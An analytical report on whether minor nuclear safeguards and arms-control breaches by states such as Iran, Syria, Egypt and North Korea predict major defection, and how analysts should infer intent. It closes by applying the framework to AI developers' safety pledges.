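In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out and that war does not suspend safeguards. They are probably right about the law. But Iran's silence about its uranium is weak evidence of its intent, because a government would hide the material whether it was planning a bomb or expecting another air raid. The same is true of the regular traffic that the IAEA saw in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium.

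Some evidence since the attacks points towards bargaining. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November Araghchi offered to negotiate over the uranium if it stayed in Iran, according to El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, testified in March that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Her testimony is somewhat credible because her government, which had gone to war with Iran less than three weeks earlier, had little reason to play down the threat. But inspectors could not check it, and Iran would not need to resume large-scale enrichment to use the uranium it already had.

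Other statements are more ominous. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reported that Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the staff of Iran's top security council, insisted in November that Iran would not give up "a single atom" of its enriched uranium. Members of parliament have also discussed leaving the NPT. One member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said senior officials had ruled this out but argued that Iran should leave once it has a nuclear weapon, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026). On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership chose to leave, the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) reported. A public threat to leave can also be a bargaining move, as it was for North Korea in 1993.

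### Why nobody can score the outcome

The evidence up to June 2025 better supports the view that Iran wanted the ability to build a bomb, and to trade that ability for sanctions relief, than the view that it had already decided to build one. Iran gave up most of its nuclear leverage in the 2015 deal, kept to the deal for more than a year after the United States left, and then advanced its programme mostly in view of inspectors. American officials continued to judge that it had not decided to make a weapon. The best evidence against this view is the programme before 2003, the secrecy over Fordow, and a stockpile of 60% uranium for which Iran had no convincing civilian need.

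Later events cannot easily settle the question. If Iran never builds a bomb, the breaches after 2019 may have been a false alarm, or the bombing may have stopped Iran from building one. If Iran does build a bomb, it may have intended to all along, or the attacks may have persuaded its leaders that they needed one. The American withdrawal creates a similar problem, because nobody can observe how Iran would have behaved if the deal had lasted. An analyst counting cases could therefore record a major defection before 2003 but would have to leave the outcome of the later breaches open.

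The decision whether to build a weapon may also no longer belong to the people whose record analysts have studied. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei was supreme leader when Iran hid its early work, signed the 2015 deal and began enriching to 60%. After his violent death, his son Mojtaba took over a country that had accepted limits, lost the benefits and then come under attack.

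## How often did states caught in a breach go on to a major defection?

The IAEA's Director General has reported safeguards breaches by eight states, including Iran, to the Board of Governors. Seven of the eight had sought a nuclear weapon at some point, but only North Korea has tested one, so counting only tests would make most breaches look like false alarms. The weapons programmes began before the Board heard about the breaches, and nobody has shown that any of the eight states started one afterwards.

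| State | What came to light | Who disclosed it | How the state responded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A secret enrichment programme and a few grams of plutonium | Inspectors with special powers after the 1991 war | Denied it, then admitted it in stages | The programme ended; a US-led invasion came in 2003 |
| Romania | About 100 milligrams of plutonium, separated in 1985 | A new Romanian government, 1992 | Asked for a special inspection | No bomb |
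| North Korea | Plutonium that did not match its declaration | IAEA inspectors, 1992 | Refused a special inspection | Left the NPT in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iran | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium work | An exile group, 2002 | Cooperated in part, but went on hiding some work | Still open |
| Libya | A weapons programme based on enrichment | Libya, 2003 | Gave up its equipment and documents | No bomb |
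| South Korea | Milligrams of enriched uranium, under a gram of plutonium | South Korea, 2004 | Cooperated | No bomb |
| Egypt | Unreported uranium, thorium and laboratories | The IAEA, 2004 | Cooperated | No bomb |
| Syria | An undeclared reactor | Outside information, after Israel bombed the site in 2007 | Cleared the site and refused wider access | Settled in 2026 under a new government |

According to UNIDIR, the IAEA's ordinary methods detected only the North Korean and Egyptian breaches. None of the eight states had an Additional Protocol in force at the time of its breach. The list therefore depends heavily on which governments chose to confess and which ones foreign intelligence services were watching.

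### Small breaches in Romania, South Korea and Egypt

In May 1992 Romania told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium in a laboratory in December 1985, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. That was an eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity. Romanians had overthrown Ceaușescu in 1989, and the new government invited inspectors to check its account. The IAEA's Board saw no need for further action. In 2004 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all of Romania's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

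The experiment may have been part of a larger weapons effort, since Kaplow includes Romania among the states that sought nuclear weapons in the 1980s. An inspector who had found the plutonium in 1986 might have concluded that Ceaușescu wanted a bomb, and would probably have been right. But Romania did not build one, because a revolution removed him from power.

In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982 and made about 150 kg of natural uranium metal in the 1980s, all without telling the IAEA. The government said it had not known about or authorised the experiments.

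In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), Goldschmidt rejects the idea that South Korea's unreported work amounted to minor reporting mistakes. Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department when South Korea came forward, notes that the work had gone on for years and that the government at first took steps that could look like concealment. He thinks the Board was lenient partly for political reasons, since South Korea was taking part in talks about North Korea's nuclear programme and the Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance for much worse violations.

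South Korea ran a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s under President Park Chung-hee and gave it up under American pressure. The enrichment experiments took place in 2000, more than 20 years later and under an elected government, so they are weak evidence that the programme had survived. The IAEA concluded in 2007 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

In 2004, IAEA staff discovered Egypt's breaches by comparing its declarations with other information, including scientific publications. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of thorium compounds and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%. Between 1990 and 2003, its scientists had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. The same steps, on a much larger scale, can produce material for a bomb.

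Egypt's uranium tetrafluoride and metal together came to about half a percent of a significant quantity. But amounts only partly distinguish Egypt from Iran. Goldschmidt points out that Iran had used only 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride to test its centrifuges, and about 400 kg of tetrafluoride in other undeclared experiments. Iran was more worrying because it was systematically concealing its work and there were signs of military involvement, neither of which investigators found in Egypt.

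Egypt said it had misunderstood its duty to report small quantities used in research. Goldschmidt calls this a weak excuse, and replies to Egypt's defenders that publishing an experiment in a journal does not satisfy the duty to report it to the IAEA. He is right about the duty, but publication is still evidence about Egypt's intent, because a government hiding a weapons programme would be unlikely to let its scientists publish the results. In its statement for 2008, the IAEA judged Egypt's explanations consistent with its own findings and closed the matter. Egypt has still not accepted an Additional Protocol, so the agency cannot rule out undeclared work there as confidently as it can in South Korea.

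### Larger breaches in Libya and Syria

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its programmes for making banned weapons. It had been working on uranium enrichment for more than a decade. It had ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges, imported about 1.7 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride in 2001, and obtained documents on how to make a nuclear weapon.

UNIDIR lists Libya, Romania and South Korea as the three states that reported themselves. But Libya came forward only after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, during which the authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The IAEA Board found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004 and praised its cooperation in the same resolution. The United States lifted some sanctions the following month, and in 2008 the agency concluded that all of Libya's nuclear material was in peaceful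 use.

Before 2004 the Board had received no report of a Libyan breach, minor or major. An analyst who relied on the Board's public findings would have had no reason to suspect Libya until its leaders confessed to a major defection.

Syria's case also began with a large violation. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern province of Deir al-Zor. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Around the time the inspectors first asked for access, Syria cleared and levelled ground and removed large containers. It also refused to let them see other suspected sites. In June 2011 the IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance for building a reactor without declaring it.

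The investigation then made little progress until rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the new government promised inspectors unrestricted access in June 2025. On 17 July 2026, the government wrote to the IAEA about a further site containing nuclear material. Inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026).

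UN inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, or roughly seven significant quantities. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* puts the fuel rods at 55 tonnes and describes the rest as scrap and waste. The rods weighed about as much as a full core for North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. American intelligence agencies believe North Korea helped Syria build its reactor. ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir* (2026) adds that Assad's government had also failed to declare a plant for making the fuel.

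IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in September 2026 that the design of Syria's reactor was very efficient for producing weapons material, but that "intentions cannot be judged". Two days later, the IAEA Board resolved without objection that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*.

The particles found in 2008 were therefore a trace of a much larger secret programme, which included a hidden reactor. At almost the same time, inspectors found similar unexpected uranium particles at a small research reactor in Damascus. In 2011 the IAEA accepted that Syria's explanation for the Damascus particles fitted its own findings, and it treated the matter as routine.

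### From none of eight to seven of eight

How many of these states committed a major defection depends on what we count.

| Definition | States that meet it | Count out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Started a weapons programme after the Board learned of the breach | None established; Iran's later intentions are disputed | 0 |
| Left the NPT | North Korea | 1 |
| Tested a nuclear weapon | North Korea | 1 |
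| Ran a weapons programme, by strong evidence | Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran | 4 |
| The same, counting Syria's reactor | Those four and Syria | 5 |
| Sought weapons at any time, by Kaplow's dates | Those five, Romania and South Korea | 7 |

UNIDIR also counts five major defections. This seems the most reasonable count, because a government that secretly builds a reactor suited to making weapons material, and makes the fuel to run it, has probably abandoned its promise not to seek a bomb. Seven is too high for this purpose. South Korea did have a weapons programme, but it ended long before the breach of 2000 and cannot have resulted from it.

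Even a count of five is too high for forecasting, because Iraq, Libya, Syria and probably Iran already had weapons programmes under way when their breaches came to light.

That leaves Romania, South Korea, Egypt and North Korea. Only North Korea built a bomb, and it is disputed whether the country had already decided to do so when inspectors took samples there in 1992.

Eight cases are too few to give a precise rate. If only nuclear tests count as major defection, the rate is one in eight, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 53%. That interval assumes the cases are a random sample of all safeguards breaches, which they are not.

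### What the eight cases leave out

Kaplow counts nine states that sought nuclear weapons while they were members of the NPT. Seven of them, all but Taiwan and Yugoslavia, are among the eight states whose breaches were reported to the Board. The eighth is Egypt, one of the treaty's roughly 175 other members without nuclear weapons. The likelihood ratio is therefore more than 130 (7/9 divided by 1/175).

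This ratio makes a breach that reaches the Board strong evidence that the state already had a weapons programme. But by Kaplow's dates, all seven programmes had begun before the Board heard of the breach, so the ratio does not measure how likely a state with no programme is to start one after inspectors catch it in a small violation. The ratio is also inflated because other governments look much harder at countries they already suspect of wanting a bomb, which makes those countries' breaches more likely to reach the Board.

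Most breaches go no further than the IAEA's annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which describes the problems the agency met that year. Goldschmidt thinks that each of Egypt's failures, taken separately, would probably have ended there too. Only member states receive the report's full text, so an outsider cannot calculate how often loyal members commit similar breaches.

Outsiders can check every member for one minor violation, missing the 18-month deadline for a safeguards agreement. Kaplow finds that in 1995 only 55% of members had an agreement in force. Some of the rest had only just joined and others had hardly any nuclear material, but many were late. Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, the four most worrying members, all had agreements in force by then, though North Korea's had been years late. An analyst who looked for likely defectors in 1995 by checking for missing agreements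 would have flagged dozens of harmless countries and missed those four.

The count also omits undetected violations. A list of known violators would not have included Iraq in 1990 or Libya in 2002. Other members may have committed breaches that nobody has found, and some of them may have considered building a weapon and dropped the idea. We do not know whether including these states would raise or lower the share of violators that go on to defect.

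War also cut several cases short. Iraq's nuclear programme ended after its defeat in 1991, and Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that the Syrian reactor could have produced material for weapons. If Israel had not bombed it, Syria might have had plutonium within a few years, though it would also have needed a way to separate the plutonium from the fuel. A count of finished bombs puts Syria in the same category as Egypt, although Syria lost a nearly complete reactor to an air raid and Egypt had failed to report some chemicals and laboratory work.

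### Taiwan's two attempts

Taiwan is missing from the list for a different reason. The United States dealt with its violations quietly. Taiwanese scientists began working towards a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970, and in 1973 it started up a Canadian-supplied research reactor that was well suited to making plutonium.

In 1976 American officials grew alarmed at signs that Taiwan was secretly working on reprocessing nuclear fuel, and at discrepancies that inspectors had noticed. That September, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel. The United States pressed for more in 1977, and Taiwan dismantled reprocessing equipment.

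Taiwan resumed the work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Taiwan shut down the reactor that year under renewed American pressure.

Taiwan's discrepancies were linked to a weapons effort, but a simple tally would count them as a false alarm because Taiwan never built a bomb. Its relapse after the first promise suggests that some officials still wanted one. American pressure worked because Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence and its reactor fuel. The same protests would have had much less effect on a country like North Korea, which relied on the United States for neither.

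### Germany before and after 1933

The best-known case of small violations before a large one is Germany's under the Versailles Treaty of 1919, which limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. In the 1920s the army kept its forbidden general staff under another name and trained pilots and tank crews at secret schools in the Soviet Union. The navy financed a firm in the Netherlands that designed submarines.

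Other governments knew about some of this. In January 1925 the Allies delayed their withdrawal from the Cologne area because Germany had not disarmed as promised. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, told the German parliament about the army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union. The Allied arms inspectors still left Germany the following month.

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. In March 1935 he openly abandoned Germany's central promise under the Treaty of Versailles, announcing that the country had an air force and would introduce conscription for an army of 36 divisions, or more than 500,000 men.

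The change of government is only part of the explanation. The earlier violations had given Hitler trained officers and tested designs, which sped up his rearmament. By 1932, before he took office, the army was planning to expand from seven infantry divisions to 21 if it mobilised. Politicians of nearly every party considered the limits unjust, and German diplomats were openly demanding equal rights to arms. A government without Hitler would probably have broken out of the limits too, though more slowly.

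The cases of Germany's former allies support this view. Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria had accepted similar limits after the war, and all three had abandoned them by the end of 1938 without a leader like Hitler. The comparison is imperfect because all three acted after Germany had shown that the victors would not enforce the rules.

Hitler explains the speed and scale of the rearmament, and the war he intended to fight with it. In 1926 an analyst could reasonably have forecast from the secret flying school that Germany would one day have an air force, but not who would be chancellor when it did. Germany's public demands for treaty revision, reported in newspapers, supported the forecast of rearmament at least as well as the secret violations did.

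### What statistical studies have tested

Kaplow's study comes closest to a statistical test, but it examines how a state responds to violations by the treaty's members in general. It covers NPT members from 1968 to 2010, except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. For each member and year, it compares whether the state had a weapons programme with how much the number of members with such programmes had changed over the previous three years.

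For each additional state in that number, the odds that a given member had a weapons programme were about twice as high. The relationship held after Kaplow allowed for wealth, recent wars, nuclear-armed rivals and alliances. It appeared only after about a quarter of members had accepted full inspections, which fits his argument that governments learn from a treaty's record only if inspectors would probably have caught any cheating.

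One weakness is that Kaplow dates programmes by when they started, not when others discovered them. Libya counts as a violator from 1970 and Syria from 2001, although Libya did not confess until 2003 and Syria's reactor became public only after the 2007 bombing. Governments could hardly have reacted to programmes they didn't know about, so some of the association may instead come from shared causes, such as general doubt about the NPT's future in the early 1970s.

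The study also cannot show whether small breaches predict large ones, because Kaplow counts a state as violating the NPT only if it is seeking nuclear weapons. He deliberately excludes small breaches, such as late safeguards agreements and inadequate notice of new facilities.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, found that NPT members were less likely than non-members to seek nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for the fact that states with little interest in such weapons are more willing to join. This partly answers the objection by Downs and colleagues that governments mostly sign treaties they would have kept anyway. But the study compares members with non-members, so it does not help to identify which members will defect.

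No published study appears to have tested whether a state's minor violations predict its later major defection. Such a test would need a dated list of small breaches by every member, including those that never defected. The best source for that list is the IAEA's annual reports, which are restricted. Even with full access, researchers would have only nine NPT members that sought weapons, by Kaplow's count, and would have to exclude any breach that came to light after the state had begun its weapons programme.

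## How should analysts infer intent from a compliance record?

No study reliably estimates how often minor violations lead to major defection, so analysts have to judge each breach on its details. They disagree about which details matter. The Reagan administration asked whether a breach was deliberate, while its critics asked whether the breach had any military effect. The physicist James Acton has argued that the IAEA should judge what a state did without trying to infer its intentions.

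### Motive, effect or conduct

In 1985 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 202, on Soviet non-compliance. Its central claim, quoted in Schneider's *Arms Control*, was that "all deliberate Soviet violations are equally important", because each one casts doubt on Moscow's commitment to arms control. In the follow-up directive of 1987, published by the U.S. State Department, Reagan insisted on strict compliance with every provision. Schneider, a critic of treaties with Moscow, argues that strictness also matters because other countries plan their defences on the assumption that treaties will hold. Russia's neighbours, for example, chose not to build intermediate-range missiles partly because they expected Russia to have none.

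Violations that are equally serious in law can differ in how informative they are. Moscow deliberately built the Krasnoyarsk radar and deliberately ran its biological weapons programme. The programme was a major defection, but the radar led to nothing larger. The directive also assumed that officials could tell which alleged violations had happened and which were deliberate. In 1985 the American list still included the nuclear testing charge, which Washington later dropped.

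The Federation of American Scientists, a group that favoured arms control, preferred to judge violations by their military effect. In 1984 it said that the administration's charges, even if all true, would amount to "not much" strategically. The United States had about 5,000 warheads on submarines that were very hard to find. Perhaps only a missile defence could threaten the country's ability to retaliate, and one vulnerable radar did not provide that. Nitze's standard for the INF Treaty was also based on military effect.

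Senator Wallop wanted to judge Soviet conduct by its strategic effect, which he found alarming. His essay, in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), describes how Soviet crews practised reloading missile silos during war games in 1980. Reloading took a few days. SALT II restricted "rapid" reloading without defining the word, and two senators were arguing over whether a few days was rapid. Wallop thought the legal question hardly mattered because, in his view, the drills showed that the Soviet Union was planning what to do after a first nuclear exchange.

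The military-effect standard is a good guide to how urgently a country must respond, but a poor guide to what the violator will do next. The residue in North Korea's glove boxes had no military effect, yet it was among the best early evidence of hidden plutonium. The threshold for a significant violation also changes. The Washington Times (2013) published an argument that modest Russian cheating, which would have changed little at Cold War force levels, could upset the balance once American forces were much smaller.

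In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, Acton (2009) argues that IAEA inspectors do not and could not assess a state's intentions, although the agency attaches importance to them. In his view, governments then argue endlessly about ambiguous activities, which makes decisive action less likely and weakens the rules. In Arms Control Wonk's *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009), Acton finds a precedent for rules that do not depend on intent in an early American plan for international control of nuclear energy. The plan would have forbidden any country to mine uranium or build a reactor on its own. An inspector who found a secret mine would not have needed to determine its purpose, since "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

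The NPT does not ban centrifuges, so the same type of centrifuge may be lawful in one country and part of a bomb programme in another. To get round this, Acton (2009), in *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, proposes that NPT members agree to assume that the most serious cases of deliberate non-compliance with safeguards also violate Article II, the promise not to make nuclear weapons.

Analysts would still have to judge intent when deciding whether a breach was deliberate. But that is a narrower question than whether a government wants a bomb, and they can often answer it from physical evidence, such as shrubs planted to hide a nuclear waste store.

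Acton's rule may suit the IAEA, whose Board has to decide whether a state broke an agreement. It suits intelligence analysts less well, because they cannot forecast what a government will do without some view of what it wants.

### How politics gets into the evidence

Officials decide which violations to list before an analyst reads the record. Politicians who have staked their reputations on a treaty have reason to keep the list short. Wallop, drawing on Iklé, pointed out that a leader who announces a violation must then propose a policy to make up for it. Schneider cites a finding by the Senate's intelligence committee that Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the first SALT agreements, "wanted to avoid any written judgment" that Moscow had violated them.

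Reagan's officials had the opposite incentive, since Soviet violations helped them argue for missile defence. Agencies also negotiated the wording of the findings. A White House staff memo from February 1987, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes how that year's directive was drafted. Staff took the introduction from wording the agencies had already approved, then quietly went over the draft with a representative of the CIA director to "fireproof" it. This is ordinary bureaucratic care, but it means that a phrase such as "likely violation" may reflect what several agencies could agree to sign as much as what the evidence showed.

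Goldschmidt found a similar problem at the IAEA by comparing four of the Secretariat's reports to the Board between 2003 and 2005. The reports on Iran and Libya described breaches of the "obligation to comply" with safeguards, while those on South Korea and Egypt described failures to report. The Board passed resolutions finding Iran and Libya in non-compliance, but ended its discussions of South Korea and Egypt with a chairman's summary. Iran later used the inconsistent wording to claim that its referral to the Security Council had no legal basis, because inspectors had never concluded that there was "non-compliance". Goldschmidt answers that the report on Libya had not used the word either.

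Goldschmidt accepts that Egypt's conduct was much less worrying than Iran's. He wants the IAEA Board to find both states non-compliant but vary the consequences. Any special report on a state would count by default as a report of non-compliance. Libya's referral to the Security Council brought no penalties, which suggests that this approach could work. IAEA staff might write fewer special reports if each one amounted to an accusation, but Goldschmidt thinks this risk is small because no official would want to have left out the first sign of a secret programme.

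Findlay doubts that any definition would end these arguments, because governments with different interests and allies make the final judgement. A careful definition is least useful in marginal cases, where a state's conduct is suspicious but not damning. Findlay would leave the Secretariat and the Board free to judge each case, and would have the annual Safeguards Implementation Report published with more detail on individual states.

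Findlay is probably right about definitions. Goldschmidt's own criteria include whether a state deliberately concealed its work, and governments will disagree about that. Publishing the annual report would help forecasting more than a better definition would, because outsiders could see how often loyal members commit the same lapses as future defectors. Until then, analysts should rely more on what inspectors measured and when than on the Board's labels.

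### Six indicators and where they fail

Analysts have often treated six features of a breach, or of the state's reaction to it, as evidence of intent. Each fits at least one case well but fails badly in another.

| Possible indicator | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure suggests the breach was harmless | South Korea came forward in 2004, and inspectors found no weapons programme | Libya came forward in 2003 and did have a weapons programme |
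| Correction when challenged suggests good faith | The Soviet Union corrected its INF data and kept destroying missiles | Taiwan dismantled reprocessing equipment in 1977 and resumed the work in the 1980s |
| Obstruction of inspectors suggests a hidden programme | Syria refused wider access and had built a secret reactor | Iraq obstructed inspectors after destroying its weapons |
| A false cover story suggests a major defection | Moscow blamed infected meat for anthrax from a military site | Moscow said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space |
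| A link to the banned capability suggests a plan to acquire it | North Korea hid plutonium production and later tested a bomb | Egyptian scientists secretly irradiated and dissolved uranium, but inspectors found no weapons programme |
| A high-level decision suggests a wider plan | Iran's government directed weapons work until 2003, according to American intelligence | The Politburo reportedly approved the Krasnoyarsk radar, but no nationwide defence followed |

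A confession is better evidence of innocence if the state had little reason to expect exposure. Libya confessed only after the seizure of its centrifuge parts. Even South Korea confessed just after accepting an Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors a better chance of finding the experiments themselves. A confession may also be a better guide to a state's later conduct than to its earlier conduct. Libya's confession revealed a major defection but led to the end of the programme.

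When a state corrects a violation, analysts should look at what it gave up. The Soviet Union gave up nothing when it redrew the boundary of a missile site. Taiwan gave up equipment but kept its reactor and scientists, so it could start again. The National Institute for Public Policy found that Germany in the 1920s and Iraq in the 1990s tried to appease their accusers with partial compliance once they were caught, and that North Korea did the same to a lesser extent. A correction is therefore strong evidence only if it removes something the state would need for a major defection and could not quickly replace.

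Obstruction is hard to interpret because governments have many things to hide from foreign inspectors. Saddam Hussein, for example, feared for his life and wanted Iran to think he might still be armed. A precise request with a deadline can reduce the ambiguity. Goldschmidt argued in 2009 that the Board should have given Syria 30 days to open the suspected sites and supply the relevant records, and then asked for a special inspection. Syria could still have refused, but only by denying access to particular places that inspectors had technical reasons to visit. North Korea's refusal in 1993 was informative for the same reason.

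A false cover story shows that a government is hiding something, but not how serious the hidden activity is. Moscow lied about both the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and the Krasnoyarsk radar, so the lies did not help analysts distinguish a banned weapons programme from an early-warning station built in a prohibited location.

The link between a breach and the banned capability is the most useful of the six for deciding where to look next, because analysts can infer from it what else a state would need. For example, a bomb programme that has made plutonium also needs people working on explosives. If investigators find no such other parts, as in Egypt, a single link is weak evidence, because a country could have an ordinary interest in the same chemistry.

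Analysts rarely have evidence of a high-level decision at the time, and even when they do, it can mislead them about what the leaders intended. The Politburo approved a radar at an illegal site because a legal one would have cost more. An analyst who had learned of the decision in 1979, but not the reasons for it, might have become more confident that a nationwide missile defence was planned.

Several of these indicators can have the same cause. A secretive government will often obstruct inspectors, tell them a false story and correct its declarations only under pressure, no matter what it is hiding. In that case, the three indicators together are closer to one warning than to three independent ones.

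### The response is part of the forecast

A violator's next step depends partly on how other governments respond. Suppose 100 states commit the same breach, and 30 of them would go on to a major defection if nobody objected. If protests dissuade 20 of those 30, an analyst checking the record would find that 10% of violators defected. An official might conclude that the breach was fairly harmless and stop protesting, and the rate would then rise to 30%.

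Schneider believes that American silence encouraged more Soviet and Russian cheating. The evidence is weak, because nobody can observe what Moscow would have done if Washington had protested. Even the link between American tolerance of earlier inland radars and the later building of the radar at Krasnoyarsk is speculation.

Protests do not always work. Washington raised the issue of Russia's banned cruise missile in 2013, but Russia later deployed it. A challenge can also hasten defection. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT 15 days after the IAEA Board backed a special inspection. The National Institute for Public Policy concluded that the December 1998 bombing of Iraq, a response to Iraqi obstruction, was counterproductive.

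Of the institute's four cases, only the dispute over Krasnoyarsk ended in peaceful compliance. The institute chose violations that lasted for years, which left out breaches that states corrected after a quiet conversation. The four cases therefore probably understate how often enforcement works.

Analysts can avoid some of this confusion by giving separate forecasts for each likely response. To do so, they need to know which responses their government is considering. In 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to prepare a range of proportionate measures in case the Soviet Union resumed work at Krasnoyarsk or refused to correct the violation, according to *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci to the President’s Assistant*. The National Institute for Public Policy recommends planning even earlier, by identifying likely violations before they happen.

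### Whom governments punish and what they keep quiet

Governments punish violators selectively, so it is hard to tell from the record whether punishment works. Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* examines how other countries treated states with nuclear weapons programmes between 1957 and 2001. Kaplow estimated each state's support for nonproliferation from which of 22 nuclear agreements it had joined, much as political scientists estimate a legislator's ideology from votes. The method gives more weight to agreements that reveal more about a state's preferences.

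States whose memberships signalled stronger support for the rules were less likely to face sanctions, and other countries were less likely to consider or carry out an attack on their nuclear sites. Actual attacks were too rare to show a pattern on their own. Kaplow suggests that governments expect milder pressure to work on such states, and that they are less afraid of a bomb held by a state that has otherwise supported the rules.

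This leniency may be sensible, but a government that wants a bomb can join treaties too. Iraq and Libya both had safeguards agreements in force while they worked on nuclear weapons. Selective punishment also makes it hard to compare sanctioned states with others. If sanctioned states go on to build bombs more often, the sanctions may have failed or even provoked them, or their rivals may have correctly identified the most determined states.

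Officials also choose which violations to make public. Publicity usually helps if the violator can be shamed or pressed into correcting the breach. Goldschmidt writes that naming uncooperative states in the IAEA's annual report has often had a good effect.

Publicising a violation can do harm when the violator is unlikely to give way. Other governments learn that cheating is more common than they thought and does less damage to a state's reputation, so they feel less pressure to comply. Research on tax reporting and alcohol laws has found a similar effect on individuals. A neighbour may also start a weapons programme because it now knows about the threat. A government that discovers a violation therefore has a reason to keep it secret if it cannot reverse the violation and expects others to follow.

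American officials reasoned this way about Israel in 1969. They had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up, and they feared that Arab states would seek their own bombs or Soviet nuclear protection. Henry Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and the United States agreed to keep quiet as long as Israel did. Israel had not joined the NPT, so it was not breaking the treaty, but Washington worried that an open Israeli bomb would discourage others from joining. The United States also withheld information about programmes in India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. It did not hide Brazil's programme, and there it expected little cooperation but also little risk that other countries would follow.

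These decisions show that American officials feared other countries would follow Israel, but not whether those countries would have done so. Even when violations are kept secret, governments that suspect them may lose confidence in the treaty. Secrecy also leaves gaps in the public record, and if officials tend to hide the programmes they think they cannot stop, an analyst who relies on published violations will undercount the most determined states.

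### An order of questions for a new breach

The National Institute for Public Policy asked the same 12 questions about each of its cases, including what the violator hoped to gain and whether it had accepted the agreement under duress. The shorter list below is for a newly discovered breach, and it starts with questions that may show there is little to explain. If the state could break out within weeks, governments should prepare a response while analysts are still working through the list. By 2024, Iran could have produced the material for a bomb that quickly.

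1. **Did it happen?** Find out how the measurement was made and who gains from the accusation. The supposed Soviet violations of the nuclear test limit came largely from an inadequate correction for geology.
2. **How often do loyal states do the same?** A missed deadline for a safeguards agreement reveals little, because by Kaplow's count the average delay is nearly ten years.
3. **When did it happen, and who was in charge?** Romania's plutonium was evidence about Ceaușescu, whom Romanians had already overthrown.
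4. **What else would have to exist if this were part of a major defection?** List the missing parts, such as interceptors for a missile defence or waste from separating plutonium, and look for them.
5. **Which single piece of access would best separate the explanations?** Ask for it, with a deadline. Before the answer comes, write down what a loyal state with other secrets would do, so that a refusal does not automatically count as guilt.
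6. **What did the state give up, and could it get it back?** An apology or a corrected form costs little. Dismantling a plant costs much more.
7. **Does the state have a reason to want out of the treaty?** Look at what its officials say openly as well as what they hide. Germany in the 1920s and Russia in the 2000s both complained publicly about limits that they later broke on a large scale.
8. **What will other governments do about it?** Give one forecast for a firm response and another for silence, and say what evidence would change each of them.

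## What does the record suggest about AI developers' pledges?

Those questions help only if a promise is definite and someone else can check it. Neither condition reliably holds for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They wrote most of their safety pledges themselves and can usually rewrite them, and no body like the IAEA inspects their work.

### What developers have promised, and who checks

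A developer's main pledge is its safety framework, a published statement of the risks it will test for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework's highest threshold for hacking ability is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Such a model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

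A minor violation of a framework would be a breach that does not by itself expose people to serious danger, such as a late safety report. A major defection would be abandoning the central promise by developing or releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards the company had said were necessary.

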